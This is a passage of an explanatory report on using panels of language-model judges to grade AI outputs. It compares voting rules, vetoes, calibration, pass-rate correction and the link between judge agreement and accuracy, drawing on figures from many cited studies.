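Panels do better relative to their best member when their judges are more evenly matched. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong panel and a weak one. Each judge compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers measured instability, the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

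| Panel and question set | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judges, answers of varied quality | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Strong judges, answers of similar quality | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Weak judges, answers of varied quality | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Weak judges, answers of similar quality | 0.415 | 0.400 |

Each panel was slightly more stable than its best member. But the panel of three weak judges was still less stable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best strong judge, on its own.

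A stable judge can still be inaccurate, because it can make the same mistake in both orders. Among 13 single judges, though, the less stable ones tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, a test with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). That relationship may not hold for panels, because voting can remove random variation without correcting the errors that judges share.

A panel of similarly accurate judges may not outperform its best member if their errors overlap heavily. In Kohli's nine-judge study, the best single judge matched or beat the full panel in every condition.

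### Bias and agreement with people

A panel can reduce the average error in a set of scores without getting many more individual verdicts right. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured bias, the average amount by which a judge scores higher or lower than people do. They combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales to make 120 judges, which rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. Panels of three judges using different models had 37.0% less bias than the average single judge on sentiment and 34.6% less on toxicity.

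In those groups, the prompts and rating scales could differ too. When all three judges used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. The original biases were only 0.07 and 0.16 points on a scale of 1 to 7, so even the larger reductions amount to about 0.03 and 0.06 points.

Some reduction in bias was almost certain, because when a panel averages its judges' scores, its bias is the average of theirs. If three judges have biases of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05, the panel's bias is 0.05, while the average size of the judges' biases is 0.12. Biases in opposite directions cancel, so the panel is as biased as its average judge only when all the biases run in the same direction. The experiment shows how much cancellation to expect, but it couldn't have found an averaging panel more biased than its average judge, although a panel that takes a majority vote on each output can be.

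Lower bias is useful to a company that tracks its agent's average score from week to week. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular reply can go to a customer, because a judge with no bias can still get every score wrong, for example by scoring half the replies a point too high and half a point too low.

*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with people on individual verdicts. In this benchmark, coding agents review real design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes and try to find the problems that expert reviewers later raised. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each grade every criterion three times. A verdict is 1 if the agent's review meets the criterion, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and the criterion's score is the median of the nine verdicts.

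Two human reviewers graded 852 of the same items. A single judgment matched the first reviewer 91.3% of the time and the second 88.5%. The majority of nine matched them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time, a gain of about one percentage point with each. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 89.6% of items, so no grader could have matched them more than 94.8% of the time on average. A single judgment already averaged 89.9%, which left limited room for improvement.

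These figures compare the panel with an average judgment, so they don't show whether the panel beat the best of its three models. The judges also had a detailed rubric based on what experts had written. The benefit of a panel may be larger or smaller where the standard is vaguer.

Sometimes a panel is meant to reproduce the range of human opinion. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, an ideal panel's votes would split 60 to 40. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 judges on three sets of sentence-reasoning questions that 100 people had labelled. It compared the panel's error with the expected error from sampling *m* people's labels at random, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. The panel's error equalled that expected from 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three sets. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these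 figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

### Using labels to choose judges or estimate probabilities

A company with some reference labels can keep only its most accurate judges, or it can keep them all and learn how much to trust each one. Yanran Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared the two approaches on four benchmarks, with pools of 38 to 174 judges. Many of these were reward models, which developers train specifically to score replies. Each judge chose the better of two replies, and the method turned the votes into a probability that a given reply was better:

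1. Use the labelled half of the items to estimate each judge's accuracy.
2. Add up the judges' votes, giving more weight to accurate judges.
3. Convert the total into a probability, then adjust it with a curve fitted to the labelled items, to correct for overconfidence.
4. Test the probabilities on the other half of the items.

Li scored the probabilities by log loss, which is −ln(*q*) for each item, where *q* is the probability given to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when *q* is 90% and 2.30 when *q* is 10%. On RewardBench 2, the full panel of 174 had an average log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. The full panel also beat the top five on the other three benchmarks, though by less.

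Without the final adjustment, using only the most accurate judges gave higher accuracy than using all of them. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, a majority vote of all 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy raised this to 73.9%, while the three most accurate judges reached 80.3%.

In theory, even weak judges can improve probabilities. Someone who knew exactly how every judge's votes related to the truth could never do worse, on average, by seeing one more vote, because they could ignore it if it was uninformative. They could even use a judge that is right only 30% of the time by reversing its votes. A majority vote can't ignore or reverse a judge's votes, so each weak judge dilutes the good ones. In practice, a company has to learn how votes relate to the truth from limited labels, and the theory does not determine how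 many labels it needs.

However, the reported losses are surprisingly low. When a panel picks the wrong answer, it gives the correct one a probability below 50%, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69. The full panel's average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench therefore means it picked the wrong answer on at most 2.3% of pairs. Before the adjustment for overconfidence, the same weighted votes were wrong on 26.1% of pairs. The adjustment changes how extreme the probabilities are, and would not normally remove more than nine-tenths of the errors. The result needs an independent check before a company relies on it.

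The most accurate judges do not always make the most accurate panel. Li, Yu and Li compared every possible panel of five and of seven judges from their pool, on the three sentence-reasoning datasets and a dataset of online comments. For each panel size on each dataset, at least one panel was both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of top-ranked judges.

Replacing one or two judges on a panel raised its accuracy by only 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points, and a builder would need labels to find these swaps. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, but the removed judges had made many of the same errors as the ones that stayed.

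### One model in several roles

A builder can also make a panel from a single model by giving each copy a different role, and perhaps letting the copies debate. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested this with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, which decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One copy was a skeptic that looked for unsupported details, one was an advocate that accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and one was a domain expert that checked names, quantities and coverage. They first answered separately, then read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts. Normally two matching votes decided the outcome. The process took six calls per item.

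Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single judge's to 4.4 points below it. The panel was clearly more accurate on two datasets, clearly less accurate on one, and not reliably different on the other three. But the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the experiment can't show how much the roles and the debate contributed. On the dataset where the panel gained most, it was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for another single model that Ji tried.

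Giving the copies different roles did not make their errors independent. The correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was between 0.67 and 0.93, depending on the dataset. The skeptic's errors were more distinct on some datasets, but on one their correlation with the advocate's was 0.98. Pooled over all six datasets, the three pairs of roles had an average correlation of 0.67, which makes the panel equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

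Ji then tested seven rewrites of the role prompts on 120 new items. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by getting the panel to answer seven items on which it had previously abstained. The original prompts and all seven rewrites failed on the same 49 items. The evidence supported the claim in 40 of these, so the panel was consistently too strict.

Some evidence suggests that discussion itself can help. On one dataset, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the copies were given the earlier arguments and 78.8% when they were not. A copy may notice a detail in the evidence because another copy mentioned it. But most second-round arguments added little to what the copies had already written.

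Feng and colleagues compared a model judging alone with a debate among copies of the same model, using a framework called ChatEval in which the copies play roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. For a small Qwen model, debate raised instability from 0.129 to 0.334 when the answers varied in quality, and from 0.386 to 0.651 when they were similar. For a larger Qwen model, debate raised instability from 0.180 to 0.261 when the answers varied in quality, but lowered it from 0.649 to 0.518 when they were similar. Fewer rounds, a different set of roles or simultaneous replies did not make debate better than the single judge. Both models are small by current standards, and the test did not measure accuracy.

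Neither study gives a good reason to grade agents by calling one model several times in different roles before trying judges from other model families.

### Choosing without reference labels

Without labels, a builder can't tell whether a majority that outvotes the best judge is right. In the memory study, Claude disagreed with both other judges on 17 cases and was right on all of them, but the votes alone would have looked the same if it had been wrong.

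A panel is still a reasonable choice when several judges seem about equally good. It will usually do better than a judge picked at random, and it limits the damage from picking a bad one. Public benchmark results can help exclude weak judges, but they may not identify the best one for a particular task. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models under four combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth under two others.

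The builder can also rule out judges whose verdicts often change when the order of two replies is reversed, though a consistent judge may still be too lenient.

A small number of labels can settle whether to use the panel or a particular judge. On a panel of three that votes to accept or reject, the majority differs from a given judge only when the other two outvote that judge, so a person needs to grade only those outputs. In the memory study, that would have been 17 cases instead of 100. If the majority and the outvoted judge were equally likely to be right, the outvoted judge would be right on 15 or more of 20 such outputs only about 2% of the time. A builder who saw that result would have good reason to use that judge alone or give its vote more weight.

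## Experiments on voting rules and vetoes

Changing the voting rule makes a panel stricter or more lenient, even with the same judges. Two experiments measured this effect. The first required every judge to approve a database query, and the second compared a majority vote with a veto by any four of 14 judges.

### Unanimous committees for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, asked 15 open-weight models to write SQL database queries for 82 requests about an online shop. They labeled a query correct only if its results matched those of a human-written reference query on each of ten databases containing different data.

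The six models that wrote the most correct queries became the judges: two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, CodeGemma and Gemma 3 from Google, Phi-4 from Microsoft, and Code Llama from Meta. Each judge saw the request, the structure of the database and the proposed query, and graded all 492 queries that the six models had written. Ullah and Serwadda then formed all 63 possible committees of one to six judges. A committee accepted a query only if every member did.

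Each committee's score was Youden's J, which is the share of good outputs accepted (the true positive rate) minus the share of bad outputs accepted (the false positive rate). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate. The table gives approximate results.

| Judges | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all by some judges, far fewer by others | Over 60% by the most lenient judges | Just below 0.4 for the best judge |
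| 2 or 3 | Nearly all by the best committees | Just under 60% by the best committees | Slightly higher for the best committees |
| 4 or 5 | Noticeably fewer | Few, with little variation between committees | Similar for most committees |
| 6 | Continues the decline | Continues the decline | Not plotted |

Adding a judge to a unanimous committee raises J only if that judge blocks a larger share of the wrong queries than of the correct ones. The best pairs and trios narrowly met this condition and still let through around half of the wrong queries.

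The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Committees with both gpt-oss models were often among the best of their size, while those with Gemma 3 or Code Llama were more often near the bottom. Ullah and Serwadda had chosen judges for their skill at writing SQL, which did not guarantee good judgment. CodeGemma answered almost every request correctly, yet was the worst single judge, with a J near or below zero for almost every model's queries.

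Results also depended on which model had written the query. The larger gpt-oss model, judging alone, had a J above 0.8 on Code Llama's queries but below 0.4 over all 492 queries. Such differences remained even in committees of five. A company whose queries all come from one model should therefore test its panel on that model's queries.

Ullah and Serwadda compared committees that included the model that wrote the query with committees that excluded it. Including the writer worked well for the strongest models, and some pairs reached a J close to 1 on queries written by one of their members. But Code Llama had a J of about 0 on its own queries. These per-model results are uncertain because five of the six models made very few mistakes, so a J near 1 may depend on a handful of wrong queries.

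Ullah and Serwadda chose unanimity because a wrong query can silently corrupt an analysis, whereas a rejected one goes to a person. They did not test majority voting, so their results don't show whether unanimous committees do better than a majority.

### A majority vote against a four-vote veto

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the 14-judge test by AICET mentioned earlier, compared voting rules. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Some of the invalid feedback suggested wrong fixes, and some referred to code that was not in the student's program.

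Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

A majority vote did not correct this leniency, and its true negative rate was only 19.2%. The veto, which failed any item with at least four rejections, raised the true negative rate to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. At those rates, the veto rejected about 140 invalid and 248 valid items in the labelled set, so nearly two in three of its rejections were mistakes.

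Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid. They scored each method by its largest error across the six labelled models. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one model. After the researchers repaired many missing votes, the largest error was 4.8 points for majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

The veto's estimates were accurate partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It wrongly accepted about 313 items and wrongly rejected 248, so it passed 93.5% of items, close to the 92.4% that were valid. With the same error rates, it would pass 82% of a batch in which only half the feedback was valid.

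The best number of votes for a veto therefore depends on the judges' error rates and on how common bad outputs are. Jain and colleagues had to compare different numbers against the human labels to find that four worked best. A veto would be the wrong correction for a panel that is already too strict. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges graded 3,241 computer programs by majority vote. Their errors in close votes were more often false rejects than false accepts, and a veto would have added more false rejects. In one case, they rejected a correct program by four votes to three after one judge worked out the underlying formula wrongly.

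### How missing votes affected each rule

In the feedback study, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, about 1.4 per item. Some judges misquoted the feedback they were grading or gave line numbers in the wrong format, so the program could not match their verdicts to the items. Others invented labels such as "partially valid".

The majority rule passed an item only if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. Under the veto, a missing vote had the same effect as an acceptance, because an item failed only if at least four judges called it invalid. For example, an item with seven valid votes and seven missing votes would fail under the majority rule but pass under the veto.

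Because most of the feedback was valid, failing items by default caused large errors. With the original votes, the majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points. That error must have been an underestimate of the model's quality, since restoring missing votes can only add passes under that rule. The missing votes must also have clustered on the same items, because fewer than one item in 5,000 would have lost seven votes if they had been spread at random.

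Jain and colleagues then standardised the labels, matched misquoted feedback by its similarity to the original, and corrected line numbers. These repairs cut the missing votes to 3.5% and the majority's largest error to 4.8 points. They made little difference to the veto, whose largest error fell from 4.4 points on the original votes to 2.8.

If no votes were missing, the four-vote veto would be the same as requiring 11 of 14 judges to accept. When judges malfunction, a rule that counts acceptances will fail good outputs, while a rule that counts rejections will pass some bad ones. Taking a majority of only the valid votes, with a quorum, avoids failing good outputs because of missing votes.

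### Correcting a pass rate

A company that knows its panel's error rates can correct the pass rate for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If θ is the true share of good outputs, the panel's expected pass rate p is

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. The first term counts good outputs that pass, and the second counts bad ones that pass. Solving for θ gives

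θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, which for the four-vote veto is 0.955 + 0.309 − 1, or 0.264. An observed pass rate of 92% implies that 87% of outputs are good (0.229 / 0.264), and an observed rate of 94% implies that 94% are (0.249 / 0.264).

This panel passes 95.5% of good outputs and 69.1% of bad ones, so its pass rate would fall by only 26.4 points even if every output changed from good to bad. Each point of change in the pass rate therefore represents 3.8 points of change in quality. A two-point drop in the observed pass rate corresponds to a drop of almost eight points in quality, and the share of bad outputs more than doubles, from about 6% to 13%.

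The correction magnifies random variation by the same factor. With 1,000 outputs and an observed pass rate of 92%, sampling error is about ±1.7 points at 95% confidence. After correction it is ±6.4 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. If the company had estimated those rates from 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the margin of error would be about ±15 points under the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Both 87% and 94% would fall well within that margin.

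Fewer labelled examples are needed when the judge is more accurate. For a judge with a true positive rate of 90%, a true negative rate of 70% and an observed pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues found that about 200 labelled examples could keep the full width of the interval under ten percentage points. They also recommend labelling a small pilot sample first to work out how many more good and bad outputs to label.

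*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It argues that when a judge this weak reports no failures, a company learns almost nothing about how many there are.

### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the panel's error rates are the same on new outputs as they were on the labelled ones. Suppose 94% of outputs are good, but the panel becomes slightly stricter and accepts 93.5% of good outputs instead of 95.5%. The observed pass rate falls to 92%, and the formula, using the old error rates, estimates that only 87% of outputs are good. The company would conclude that its agent had become much worse, although only the panel had changed.

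A fall in the true negative rate matters less when bad outputs are rare. If that rate dropped by ten points, the estimate would rise from 94% to 96%. With these rates, any observed pass rate above 95.5% produces an estimate above 100%, which is a clear sign that something is wrong.

Error rates can also differ between the agents under test. The feedback study gives indirect evidence of this. If the veto's overall error rates had applied to GPT-4's feedback, of which 86.5% was valid, the veto would have overestimated the feedback's quality by 5.4 points. But its estimates were off by at most 2.8 points for any model, so its error rates on GPT-4's feedback must have been different.

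*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). A company comparing two versions of an agent should therefore label some outputs from each.

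Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, which takes the pass rate from human labels on a sample and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

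Jain and colleagues developed a regression that estimates the quality of all 14 models and the error rates of all 14 judges together. It fits 42 values to the 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of judge and model, while staying close to any human labels. Its largest error averaged 15.8 points without labels. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, and it estimates overall quality but does not identify which individual outputs are bad.

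### Taking the lowest score

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested the minimum rule, which takes the panel's lowest score, on answers to law exam questions. Three legal experts graded 50 answers from 0 to 10. For each answer, the researchers took one expert at a time and checked whether that expert's score or the panel's was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores.

The panel that took the lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B won 71.3% of these comparisons. Individually, the three judges won 66.0%, 57.3% and 52.7%. Fan and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked better than the other ways they tried of combining scores. The best panel won 76.0%, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4 alone (78.0%).

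Taking the lowest score probably helped because some of the judges were lenient, GPT-4o most of all. The rule can make a panel stricter than any of its members, since different judges give low scores to different answers. When the panel graded GPT-5's exam answers, the three judges' averages were between 76 and 78 out of 100, but the average of the lowest scores was 70. On most of the graded datasets in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judges were already too strict, so taking the lowest score would have moved the average further from the human average.

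### Choosing a rule by the cost of mistakes

The table compares four rules by applying the rates measured in the feedback study to 1,000 items, 76 of them invalid. The last column shows how many times as bad a false accept must be as a false reject for each rule's errors to do the least total harm.

| Option | Good items rejected | Bad items accepted | Cheapest when a false accept costs |
|---|---|---|---|
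| Accept everything | 0 | 76 | Less than 1.8 times as much |
| Veto by four of 14 judges | 42 | 52 | 1.8 to 6.3 times as much |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 150 | 35 | 6.3 to about 17 times as much |
| Veto by any one of 14 judges | Up to 388 | 20 to 22 | More than about 17 times as much |

A majority vote would accept 61 of the bad items. Even if majority voting rejected no good items, the four-vote veto would do less total harm once a false accept was more than 4.7 times as harmful as a false reject. Majority voting therefore suits work where the two mistakes are about equally harmful, such as grading a sample of routine conversations. A veto or a unanimous rule suits large refunds or database changes, where a person can review whatever the panel rejects. The cut-offs apply only to these judges and this mix of outputs. One strong judge can also be better than a moderate veto.

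Each of these options reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) improved on that trade-off for grading mathematical proofs. They asked a model to list specific errors in a proof, then checked each proposed error in separate calls. A proof failed only if the checks confirmed a serious error. On competition problems, with false rejects limited to 5%, this method rejected 70.4% of invalid proofs, compared with 38.4% for repeated votes on the whole proof. The main test used one model in both roles, but a cross-family panel could work the same way, with a second judge checking any error the first one names.

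### Errors that every judge misses

A veto can help only if at least one judge objects. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three had declared a claim true or false although the evidence conflicted. In 13 cases, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake. Letting any one judge flag a conflict cut the panel's error rate on such claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, close to the lowest rate any veto could achieve with those judges.

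In the feedback study, all 14 judges accepted between 26% and 29% of the invalid items. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Even the strictest veto, where one judge's rejection is enough, would have accepted the items that every judge missed, while rejecting up to 42% of the valid feedback. The votes on those missed items are the same as the votes on valid items that all 14 judges accepted, so finding the invalid ones takes an exact check, a person, or a judge that does not miss the same errors.

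## Whether agreement predicts accuracy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence and a two-to-one verdict as medium-confidence. That is reasonable only if unanimous verdicts are usually right. One panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, while a small model's unanimous answers to hard medical questions were wrong 79% of the time.

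"Agreement" can refer to three different measurements. Self-agreement is how often one model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Item agreement is whether different judges give the same verdict on one output. Ranking agreement is whether judges put several systems in the same order. A company deciding whether to trust a single verdict needs to know about item agreement, and high ranking agreement is a poor substitute for it.

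### Agreement on rankings

For *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), 23 models answered 74 questions from Brazilian entrance exams for the magistracy. Four language-model judges, two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored every answer from 0 to 10 against the official marking guide. The judges ranked the models almost identically. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.984.

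Each ranking used a model's average score over all 74 questions, and averaging removes most random error. If a judge's score for a single answer is typically off by two points in a random direction, its average over 74 answers is typically off by only 2/√74, or 0.23 points. The models' averages ranged from 1.8 to 7.0, so four such judges would produce similar rankings even though their individual scores would be unreliable.

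A judge that is equally lenient to every model also leaves the ranking unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro gave the top model an average of 7.43, and GPT-5.1 gave it 6.45. Both ranked it first, but only Gemini 3 Pro's average would meet a pass mark of 7.

Pires and colleagues checked whether the judges could recognise excellent work. They had GPT-5.2 write answers using the marking guide, and the judges gave these an average of 9.96. But recognising an answer written to the guide is easier than grading one that is partly right. The benchmark has no human grades for comparison, and Pires and colleagues caution that judges can agree and still be wrong.

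### Unanimous and split verdicts

In a nine-judge study, Kohli directly measured agreement on each item. The judges chose among three possible relationships between two sentences. The table shows how often the panel's verdict matched the reference label at each vote split, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Votes | Items | Accuracy | 95% interval | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
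| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 87–94% | 29 |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 72–84% | 38 |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 54–71% | 49 |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 56–72% | 51 |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 38–56% | 62 |
| All three answers got votes | 111 | 54% | 45–63% | 51 |

Agreement predicted accuracy. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the 681 split ones. But agreement was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. The error rate was more than twice as high with one dissenting vote as with none. Beyond that, the exact count mattered less, and the panel was about as accurate at 6–3 as at 7–2.

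The panel made about 29 errors on unanimous items and 251 on split ones. A person who reviewed every split item would therefore see 90% of the errors, but would have to read 68% of the items. A random sample of the same size would contain 68% of the errors. If the reviewer also skipped the 8–1 splits, they would read 50% of the items and still see 76% of the errors.

These shares would not apply to a company's own traffic, because the test contained unusually many contested items. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement from a dataset that already favoured contested ones.

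If a panel were instead unanimous on 900 of 1,000 outputs, with the same error rates, it would make about 82 errors on unanimous outputs and 37 on split ones. Reviewing every split output would then expose only 31% of all the errors. The error rates would probably change too, since unanimous verdicts on easy outputs should be right more often.

Panels that can only accept or reject also give reviewers less warning when every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they were unanimous on only 29. On the other 22, they split between the two wrong answers, which would have alerted a reviewer. If only one wrong answer had been available, they would have agreed on all 51.

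### Judges that agree more with each other than with people

Panels match people well when the right verdict is clear to people. In *SLR-Eval*, where a panel grades agents' reviews of software designs, the majority of nine judgments matched the human verdict on 95.8% of the 763 criteria on which both human reviewers agreed. Because those criteria were selected by human agreement, the figure doesn't measure how accurate the panel is when its judges are unanimous. A company that sees only the panel's votes cannot tell which outputs two people would have agreed about.

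Judges can also agree because their prompt pushes them towards the same answer. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), six judges graded agents' plans for calling software tools. They gave marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for four qualities, such as choosing the right tools and calling them in the right order, and a program calculated reference scores. Pairs of judges gave the same mark 79.1% of the time when they could see a correct sequence of calls, and 92.6% of the time when they could not. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.42 to 0.56, so it did not reveal the problem.

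The judges agreed more but had not become more accurate. On the hardest requests, with plans written by the weakest model, all six judges' marks were further from the program's scores when the judges did not have the correct sequence. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to their prompt, which told judges to give full marks by default. When they changed the default to half marks, the judges' average match with the program on those plans rose from 70.6% to 76.2%.

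A study of human-rights cases found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to assess 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three language-model judges compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how comprehensive each step was, from 1 to 5. The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09). But each model judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33).

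The students disagreed less than the alpha figures suggest. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were 4 or 5, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance, which alpha discounts. The judges did not always agree with each other more than the students did. On whether the reasoning was concise, the judges' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

Noise in the students' ratings also limits how well any judge could match them. If alpha (0.09) is treated as the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then have an expected correlation of about √0.23, or 0.48, with that average. The judges' correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 are lower than this, but not as poor as they first appear.

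Other results suggest that the judges shared a standard that differed from the students'. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave the lowest marks to the model's discussion of whether the state had a legitimate aim. The students found more fault with its discussion of whether the restriction was necessary. But all the students and judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. The judges could therefore have identified the best prompt, although their individual ratings predicted the students' ratings poorly.

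Judges that agree can share a standard that is too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared how four judges and two clinicians rated whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. A company that relied on the judges' agreement would have thought the medical model safer than that clinician did.

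### One model agreeing with itself

There is much more data on self-agreement, which is how often a model repeats the same answer, but this evidence is indirect because the models were answering questions instead of judging outputs. One model's answers also tend to share more errors than verdicts from different judges, so agreement may predict accuracy better in a panel drawn from different model families.

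*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate course who asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For each question, Ding counted how many of the 50 answers matched the most common one and checked whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

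GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers on GPQA but had the weakest correlation between agreement and accuracy there. At least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its majority answer was right 72% of the time when agreement was high and about 38% of the time when it was not, with the second figure calculated from the published averages.

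Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of those questions. In the original order, the 50 answers could agree on a letter partly because of its position.

The models are old, and the students wrote their own prompts. Some questions may also have wrong reference answers. But in a small rerun with a fixed prompt and recorded model versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini but no more accurate. In an exploratory test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, so adding a model from a second family would not have exposed most of those errors.

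*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Ding's data to measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, and the paper describes agreement as "graded evidence, not certification".

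They also examined why wrong answers get so much agreement. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often the model chose each option, then simulated independent draws at those rates. On GPQA, the simulated draws reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen in wrong runs. A model that tends to choose a particular wrong option will therefore produce a confident-looking majority for it, and drawing more samples will only make that majority more stable.

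When questions are easy for a model, nearly all its unanimous answers are right, but agreement does little to help identify the wrong ones. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the US law-school admission test five times each. It got 97.4% of the questions right and gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions. The strongest models made few errors, and most of those recurred in all five samples.

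Stopping sampling as soon as a consensus emerges can still save money. In a simulation on his data, Ding found that this used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

### Testing a unanimous answer with counter-evidence

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for ways to tell correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. They studied a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds. The table covers questions on which all eight answers matched in the first round.

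| Question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level) | 79.0% |

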